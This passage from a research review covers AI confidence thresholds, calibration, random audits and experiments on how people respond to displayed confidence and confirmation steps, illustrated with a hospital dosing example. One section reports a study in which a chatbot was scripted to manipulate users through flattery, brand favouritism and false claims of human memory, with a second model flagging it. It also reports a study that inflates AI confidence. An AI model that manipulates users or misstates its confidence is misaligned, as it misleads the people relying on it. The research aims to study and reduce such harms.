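| Qwen2.5-14B | Science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

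The confidence scores made little difference on the science questions, because Qwen2.5-14B was accurate enough to qualify even with almost all of its answers passing the threshold. The threshold made more difference on the misconception questions, where the same model got 21.5% of all answers wrong but only 14.2% of those that passed. In one case, the model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly with a stated confidence of 90. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the question would have gone to a person.

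No combination qualified at a limit of 10%, partly because the sample was small. With 20 candidate thresholds and all 200 questions passing, the corrected bound allows at most 24 errors for a 20% limit and 8 for a 10% limit. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on the science questions implies about 16 errors in 200, twice what the 10% limit allows. Gemma3-12B's implies about 22, close enough to 24 that an unlucky sample could explain why it failed to qualify even at 20%. Failure to qualify means the evidence was insufficient, and a larger sample might change the result.

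### Moving a threshold to a new task

Shen also applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit.

| Model | Coverage on the new task | Error rate among passed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

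Nearly every answer from four of the models passed the threshold because their confidence scores were also high on the harder questions. Temperature scaling for each task lowered Gemma3-12B's error rate to 20.9%, but its coverage dropped to 34.8%. Scaling didn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

When a task becomes harder, a model's stated confidence often falls less than its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the gap depended on difficulty. When the models had to predict a person's age at death to within a year from their sex and current age, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest tests, most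 models were underconfident. A threshold set on easy cases can therefore let through too many errors on hard ones.

Other experiments have also found that thresholds can fail on new data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the error rate among passed outputs exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, even though the method kept adjusting the threshold. A transferred threshold can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold from one multiple-choice test passed none of the Qwen and Gemma models' answers on another. Rescaling confidence scores may not carry over either. One method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) was well calibrated on its original data, but did worse than raw token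 probabilities when transferred from one set of maths problems to another.

Some thresholds still work when applied to new data. *CARE* (2026) tested thresholds for limiting omissions in AI summaries of medical text. After a change of dataset, 19 of 20 stayed within the limit and the other was barely over it. The original thresholds had kept omissions well below the limit, so there was room for some increase. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found error rates broadly in line with the target when thresholds set on one test of long factual writing were used on another. A safety margin helps, but a hospital needs labelled cases from the new setting to know whether its margin is large enough.

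A new model needs its own threshold. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the age and sex of their writers. DeepSeek V4 had an average confidence of 88% and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 67% and was right 94% of the time. A shared threshold of 80% would tend to pass DeepSeek's answers and flag Claude's. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more right answers. But Lee used only three texts and chose them because they contradict stereotypes about age, so the test is weak evidence of how these models perform on other tasks.

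### How well frontier models state their confidence

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and put them three times to each of 15 leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, covers spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

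The main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Confident errors raise the score most, since a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.06 at 25%.

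| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it got 69% of the questions right. Newer models were not always better; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score.

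These results are only indirect evidence about thresholds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report AUROC, and the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. The questions are all multiple-choice and in English. The researchers keep them private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders can't inspect them. The human comparison comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

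ConfidenceBench also leaves out later models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) covers some of them. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, asked six flagship models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, and 82.9% were right. Any threshold below 90 would have flagged nothing. Claude Fable 5's scores were more useful. Of its 97 answers with a confidence of 90 or above, 94.8% were right, compared with 65% of the 20 in the 80s.

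Sánchez then mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. Of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score, 72% had a score of 80 or more. But the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, and provisional corrections lowered the share to about 50%. Errors in the answer key can therefore make a model look more overconfident than it is.

### How training changes confidence

Some overconfidence may come from how developers train reasoning models. In one common form of *reinforcement learning*, an automatic check rewards the model for each right answer. The reward does not depend on confidence, so a confident wrong answer receives the same reward as a hesitant wrong one.

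Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The effect on stated confidence was mixed. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, probably because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, closer to the high stated confidence. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which made the scores less useful for a threshold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also depends on the task. After similar training on maths, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on maths tests but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general questions.

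Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, when the true chance is 0.6, a model earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6 and 0.27 if it states 0.9.

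This training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore have missed most errors before training and very few afterwards. After training, it would also have passed far fewer answers, because average confidence fell to about 40%.

Unlike rescaling, training can change which answers get the higher scores. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, which reduced ECE to 0.128 while keeping accuracy about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. On one set of competition problems, AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.556 for stated confidence after ordinary training.

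Better calibration doesn't always improve ranking. Wang and colleagues first trained a model on examples with a wide range of confidence scores. On general questions, this reduced ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration lowered ECE to 0.182 and raised AUROC to 0.713. Even then, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 18 percentage points on average on unfamiliar tasks, so a threshold would still need testing on each new task.

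### Confident errors and random audits

A threshold never flags an error that scores above it. In the hospital's 1,000 calibrated recommendations, a threshold of 0.90 lets through 14 of the 84 expected errors. Doctors see only flagged doses, so their decisions don't record these errors. If doctors start finding fewer errors, the software may have improved, or it may be giving its errors higher confidence scores.

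A second AI model can check the cases that pass the threshold, but it may make the same mistakes. Sánchez found that the six flagship models tended to fail on the same questions, although the correlation between their results fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under the corrected scoring.

A *random audit* measures confident errors directly. The hospital draws a random sample of passed doses, and a pharmacist works out each one without seeing the software's dose or score. Sánchez checked the automatic grader similarly, fixing the sampling plan in advance and reviewing 84 answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the grader marked them. In the Utah pilot, the 10% of prescription renewals that Doctronic plans to keep checking could serve as an audit if the company chooses them at random and the reviewers judge them independently.

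The exact binomial bound applies to audits too, so 59 passed doses without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below 5%. But good software can easily fail an audit this small. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 doses is only 30%. If the hospital instead plans to check 181 doses and accepts up to four errors, the chance of passing the audit rises to 70%. Claiming an error rate below 1% requires 299 doses without an error, and claiming one below 0.1% requires 2,995.

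The bound also holds only if future cases resemble the audited ones, so the hospital has to start a new count when it updates the software or extends it to another ward. At 10 doses a week, an audit takes six weeks to reach 59 doses. The hospital would do better to audit more doses just after a change, when it knows least about the new error rate, and fewer later.

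## Experiments on showing people the AI's confidence

Even a well-tested threshold helps only if people respond sensibly to the confidence scores behind it. The least demanding way to use a score is to show it beside the recommendation, as a number, a label or a graded warning, without requiring any further action.

The idea of showing people a system's confidence predates modern AI. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that indicated how likely a problem was, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a second display, and an automated system used colours or synthetic speech to indicate the likelihood of a signal there. The researchers concluded that these graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

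Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) got a more mixed result in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000, with help from a model. They relied on the model more when its confidence was high, so their trust followed its accuracy more closely, but seeing its confidence did not make their decisions with the model more accurate. The researchers suggested that, for accuracy to improve, people also need knowledge the model lacks. If the same cases are hard for both, a low confidence score points to cases where the person would also be guessing.

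### Labels that match the answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own.

The researchers simulated the AI and scripted it to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study. They also scripted its confidence labels. On eight puzzles, right answers were labeled high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. On seven puzzles they reversed these labels, and on the other five they labeled the AI's confidence as medium.

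Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the final one when the label matched, and by 2 points when it did not. The labels affected both overreliance and underreliance. The published ratios imply that when people started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, roughly one in eight ended up wrong if the label was low and one in three if it was high. When people started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one, more accepted it than rejected it if the label was high, but rejections were several times as common as acceptances if the label was low.

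A low-confidence notice in the hospital could therefore help doctors catch a larger share of wrong doses, but also lead them to reject more correct ones. Rejecting correct doses does harm too, which lowers the best threshold.

An organisation should not expect the 20-point gain from calibrating its software. Fregosi and colleagues call a single answer "calibrated" if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and no real system achieves this on every case. Even perfectly calibrated software is wrong about 10% of the doses it recommends with 90% confidence, and the researchers would have classed each of those errors as miscalibrated. They varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was perfect on the matched puzzles and worse than chance on the others.

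No one in the experiment used a calibrated AI. All the participants saw the same AI, and its confidence labels matched its accuracy (high when it was right, low when it was wrong) on only 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. The average gain over those 15 puzzles was about 12 points. The matched and mismatched labels also appeared on different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so some of the gap between them may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

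The experiment is better evidence that people follow confidence labels even when the labels carry almost no information. Participants also rated the AI's advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label matched the answer made much less difference (2.21 versus 2.09).

In a smaller experiment, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes, with 18 people in each group. The group that saw the AI's confidence levels became more accurate but did not report more trust in the AI. However, participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then again with the extra support, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the AI's answer or from reconsidering the question.

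### Why hiding detail can help

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether people decide better with less detail. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience and asked them to approve or deny real applications whose outcomes were already known. Each correct decision earned 10 cents. For each application, a model trained on data from about 300,000 applicants estimated the probability that the loan would be repaid on time.

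That probability differs from a confidence score, because a 10% chance of repayment is a high-confidence prediction of default, while a 55% chance is a low-confidence prediction of repayment. Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and exact probability | 70% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
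| Application and whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model would have been right 82% of the time.

People may have done better with less information because seeing the model's confidence can lead them to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application because the applicant has just changed jobs. The model's estimate already accounts for the job change and still puts the chance of repayment at 55%, so the best decision is to approve. But the specialist counts the job change again, treats 55% as weak support and denies the loan.

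Now suppose the display shows only that the probability is above 50%. If applications in that group have an average probability of 80%, the message is much stronger evidence than 55% was, and the specialist approves. Hiding the number groups a case the specialist would have got wrong with cases the specialist would have got right.

This can also make some decisions worse. An application at 95% now comes with the same message, so a specialist with a very poor opinion of the applicant might deny a loan they would have approved after seeing the exact number. The display helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils, so Dreyfuss and Hoong needed an experiment as well as a theory.

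They prove that, under certain conditions, the best place for a single cut is close to the point where someone who saw only the model's output would change their decision. With equal rewards for correct approvals and correct denials, that point is a 50% chance of repayment. If a bad loan lost four times as much as a good one earned, it would be 80%. A cut at 30% groups applicants who have a 40% chance of repaying with good ones, and a cut at 70% groups applicants who have a 60% chance with bad ones. Neither cut did significantly better than showing no AI output.

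Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate when shown the result of a 50% cutoff instead of the exact probability, or about 3 points after adjusting for which applications they saw. They also decided about three seconds faster per application. But they still overruled the model often enough that their accuracy was 8 points below the model's.

These specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. The model used everything on the application form, and adding a specialist's opinion to its output did not improve predictions of repayment. In that situation, learning that a probability is close to 50% mainly encourages people to rely on their own judgement, which is worse than the model's.

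The winning display is also a recommendation with its confidence removed, since "above 50%" doesn't distinguish 51% from 99%. A confidence threshold would instead, for example, mark every application between 30% and 70% as uncertain. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test that display.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

People can add more to an AI's judgement when they have another source of information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, last revised August 2026) asked participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement and a chance to win $20, and saw the right answer after every statement. The researchers rescaled the AI's probabilities so that they were well calibrated.

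In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than chance. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

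People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%, but they still overruled the AI too often when it was confident.

The main reason seems to be participants' overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's predictions would add only 0.1. This analysis was not part of the original plan and depends on a model of how people combine evidence. Participants' reduced effort did little harm overall, but it made their own information noticeably less accurate for statements the AI rated as probably false.

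The researchers used these results to decide whether people or the AI should judge each statement. At every probability, they compared people's measured accuracy with the accuracy of following the AI, and assigned the statement to whichever was more accurate. This is the idea behind learning to defer, but with no penalty for using people's time. It produced a confidence threshold of roughly two-thirds, above which the AI decided alone.

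That is far below the thresholds calculated for the hospital, partly because the person here replaces the AI's decision instead of checking it. When the AI was confident, people's decisions were worse than its own on average, so sending them those cases would not have helped even if their work had cost nothing. The experiment also counted every error equally, whereas a wrong dose can do much more harm than a mistake about a Wikipedia fact.

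In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, and each statement the AI decided counts as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
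| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and showed people its prediction on the uncertain ones. Showing the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People can learn little from a probability near 50%. Almost all the benefit of the AI's confidence came from using it to choose which statements people saw. That supports using a threshold to divide the work, but only weakly supports displaying the score.

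A more accurate AI could change this balance. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the same statements. Agarwal and colleagues combined its predictions with the earlier participants' behaviour to estimate the effect of people using it. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case after seeing its prediction, but would rise slightly, to 86.7%, if they decided only the 13.9% of cases where they were likely to do better than the AI.

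No one has tested these estimates on new participants, who might respond differently to a stronger AI. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so its real accuracy is probably higher.

### When people barely use the score

In a trivia tournament, confidence scores seemed to have little influence on people's answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who worked in teams with a choice of 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations. The team could keep its answer, take one of the AIs' answers or give a new one.

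Across 1,440 responses, accuracy rose from 42.8% before the teams saw the AIs' answers to 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. But confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched answers. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave when they revised an answer. Players relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on confidence scores in only 2.2%.

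The teams had good reason to ignore the scores, since they were right only 52.3% of the time when they chose by confidence. Different groups of developers had built the AIs, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

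Agreement was often a better guide, but it could also mislead. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. The team did not adopt the right answer in 20 of those cases.

The evidence that players ignored confidence is indirect. A score can influence people who never mention it, and the researchers did not vary the scores at random. People may also use confidence mostly when they have little other information. Players had two answers and two explanations to compare, whereas participants in the logic-puzzle experiment had only one answer and a label.

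### Numbers, words and categories

Designers have to choose whether and how to show a confidence score. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people can read the same number differently. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But a doctor who reads "high confidence" can't tell whether one dose in 10 or one in 1,000 is likely to be wrong, and so can't judge whether a check is worth the time.

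Showing confidence in a few levels may be enough. In the fact-checking experiment, people did as well with three levels as with exact probabilities. Participants saw the average probability for each level, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. This supports rounding the numbers, but the experiment did not test whether colours or words, such as "red" or "uncertain", would work as well.

In the loan experiment, the position of the cutoff also mattered. Showing a cutoff at 50% worked better than showing the exact probability, but cutoffs at 30% and 70% did not. Specialists' preferences only partly matched which display worked. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 chose a single cutoff and 35 chose no AI.

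A designer could also exaggerate the score. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that making an AI appear more confident than it is sometimes improves people's decisions. The exaggeration may compensate for people giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade as users learn that the numbers are inflated. Exaggeration would also make some errors look more certain, and people in the logic-puzzle experiment were most likely to accept errors that looked certain.

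### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Showing the exact probability improved accuracy by 3.5 points in the fact-checking experiment and by 2 points in the loan experiment, where the improvement was not statistically significant. But the loan experiment had only about 1,500 decisions per display, which gave it a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so the two results are compatible.

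Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. The loan specialists and the fact-checkers earned money for correct decisions but still gave the AI too little weight. Neither experiment varied the payment, so larger rewards might help.

Feedback helped the trivia teams more than the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, but practice barely changed their accuracy at each level of AI probability. When two AIs disagreed, the trivia teams' success at choosing the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% during the tournament. The teams were learning which AI to believe, which may be easier than learning how much an AI's probability of 80% should change one's mind.

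The weight people give the AI also varies with the kind of user. Agarwal and colleagues compare their fact-checkers with professional radiologists in an earlier experiment, using a model in which each piece of evidence should have a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own judgement 1.6.

If a radiologist with no view of their own saw an AI probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, a weight of 0.26 would reduce those odds to about 1.8 to 1, giving an estimate of only 64%. A fact-checker in the same position would estimate 85%. But a fact-checker whose own research justified 90% would treat it as 97%. Training people to doubt themselves might therefore help the fact-checkers, but the radiologists would need more reason to believe the AI.

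Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation, that people need to know something the AI does not, fits the most results. The loan specialists had no extra information, and they would have done better by following the model than they did with any of the displays. The fact-checkers could search the web and outperformed the AI where it was uncertain. The trivia players had years of practice on questions written partly to exploit the AIs' weaknesses, and teams of players and AIs did much better than either the players or a typical AI alone.

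This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. A direct test would give half the participants a relevant fact that the AI lacked and keep everything else the same. If the explanation is right, a low-confidence notice in the hospital should help most when it reaches someone who has information the software lacks, such as a nurse who knows that the patient has drunk little since the last kidney test. A doctor looking at the same test results as the software would have less to add.

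A hospital would also differ in how often errors occur and how many cases each person sees. The simulated AI was wrong on half of the puzzles, and GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the statements. Participants worked through only a few dozen cases. A doctor whose software is wrong on one dose in 20 would go much longer between errors and could see thousands of notices in a year.

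## Experiments on steps that make people stop before accepting

A confirmation step is harder to ignore than a displayed confidence score, but people may complete it without thinking about whether the recommendation is right.

Cognitive forcing functions began in safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) list examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. According to Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, the designs withheld information or made people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did.

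According to Ghosh and colleagues, people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. A hospital that chose its confirmation step based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with a weak one, and even a strong one might be less helpful for doctors who are less inclined to check.

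Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A forced step makes skipping the check slower, but it doesn't necessarily make checking easier. If a doctor has to search three sets of records to verify a dose, an "Are you sure?" box doesn't reduce that work.

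### Questioning an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forced steps on outputs longer than a single answer. They had 214 people, most of them in the UK, review AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan of up to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and each error carried over into the draft.

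Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then completed one of four steps, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

| Group | Required step | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Pick at least one part of the plan and identify an assumption behind it | 45 |
| What-if | Pick the most critical part and consider what would happen if it changed or failed | 50 |
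| Both | Do the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise | 59 |

The researchers counted a response as overreliance if someone accepted work that contained a planted error. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. These were the only two groups that differed significantly (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points if people missed roughly half of the errors overall, or about 15 points if they missed one in five.

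None of the three exercises did significantly better than clicking "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but their results support only the narrower claim that it worked better than the what-if exercise. A hospital deciding whether to replace a click with a question would need to know whether the question works better than the click, and these results are inconclusive on that.

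The published effect size implies that the statistical test counted 285 separate judgements, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups. One careless person can miss all three errors, so treating the judgements as independent makes a chance difference look more significant than it is.

The researchers also fitted a model that accounts for repeated judgements by the same person, but its results contradict the main analysis. The model's estimated accuracy is 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group, whereas the assumptions group was the most accurate in the main analysis. Estimated accuracy is also higher on the tasks with planted errors, whereas it was lower in the main analysis. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted wrong judgements, although the paper defines the outcome as right judgements. If so, the results would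 favour the assumptions exercise over the click, but the paper's two tests of that comparison gave different results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

Adding the what-if exercise to the assumptions exercise did not significantly reduce overreliance. People found the combination slightly more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone (r = 0.12, also on a scale from 0 to 1), but they rated it more helpful than either the assumptions exercise (r = 0.17) or the what-if exercise (r = 0.10).

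Ghosh and colleagues also report that people rated the what-if exercise as more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but the difference was not statistically significant. When 12 other people tried both exercises and the plain click in interviews, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise. People's preferences therefore conflict less with what works here than in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment.

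The interviews suggest that the assumptions exercise could help by getting people to look more closely at the plan. One participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked for an assumption, the participant went back to part of the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source document. Five of the 12 participants had started with the draft instead of the plan, and the exercises made them look at parts of the plan they had skipped.

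All the planted errors were in the plans, so any exercise that directed people to the plans improved their chance of finding one. The what-if exercise directed them to the part they considered most critical, which might not contain an error. The assumptions exercise let them examine several parts, and on average they examined more than the one required. This may explain the difference between the exercises, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

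In the hospital, the equivalent would be to ask the doctor what assumptions the recommended dose depends on. The doctor might then notice that the software had used a kidney test from before the patient's condition worsened. A generic request to confirm the dose doesn't direct the doctor to those assumptions.

### A warning with and without a written reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning that people could dismiss with the same warning requiring a written reply. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For 10 of its 28 replies, a script instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories.

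A second AI model checked each reply. When it detected manipulation, two of the groups saw an animated dog that barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question to encourage reflection. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a response before continuing the conversation. Two more groups received a briefing on manipulation beforehand, and one also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group got no help.

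| Group | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help. At one point the chatbot promoted a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

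The researchers had predicted that the warning with a compulsory reply would work best, but its result did not differ significantly from either no help or the dismissable warning. The 9-point gap between the two warnings has a margin of error of about 10 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The compulsory reply may therefore have weakened the warning considerably or made little difference, but it is very unlikely to have improved it substantially.

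One reason may be that the reply had no minimum length and did not have to make sense, so someone who wanted to get back to planning a holiday could type a single word. The typed reason on the hospital's list of possible steps has the same weakness, because software can check that a doctor has written something much more easily than whether the doctor has thought about the dose.

The warnings appeared only when triggered, and the trigger worked fairly well. The published error counts imply that people in the two warning groups received about 13 warnings each, of which about nine, or roughly 70%, followed a scripted manipulation. If a warning had followed every reply, 36% would have been relevant. But the trigger was another model's judgement of what the chatbot had written, not the chatbot's confidence in its answer. No group received warnings at random, so the experiment cannot separate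 the benefit of good timing from the benefit of any interruption.

A manipulative suggestion can still be worth following. For example, a chatbot can flatter someone and then suggest a good museum. Lower compliance is therefore only a rough sign that people catch a larger share of bad suggestions, because some of the suggestions they declined may have been worth accepting.

People could flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80% never flagged a scripted manipulation. The dismissible warning changed their choices but did not significantly increase how often they flagged messages or how much manipulation they reported afterwards. A hospital that judged its confirmation step only by the problems doctors report could miss an effect on the doses they choose.

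Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite further contrary evidence from a higher-stakes task, an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric violence-risk decisions with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Such people also benefited less in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a step will work on its wards because it worked in another task.

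### Pausing people when their trust is high

A system can also add a step only when a person seems likely to accept bad advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used people's ratings of their own trust in the AI to choose those moments. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In some experiments, people with degrees answered science questions, and in others, doctors diagnosed synthetic patients.

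Having doctors answer before they see the AI's diagnosis is a cognitive forcing function, but it did not stop overreliance. When their trust was high, doctors who had first chosen a different diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Low trust caused underreliance. When doctors had initially disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

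Srinivasan and Thomason then tested a forced pause on the science questions. If a participant's latest trust rating was above 8, the software showed the AI's answer, asked them to consider it carefully and blocked the final decision for 10 seconds. If the rating was below 5, another version displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before showing the answer, although the AI did no extra processing.

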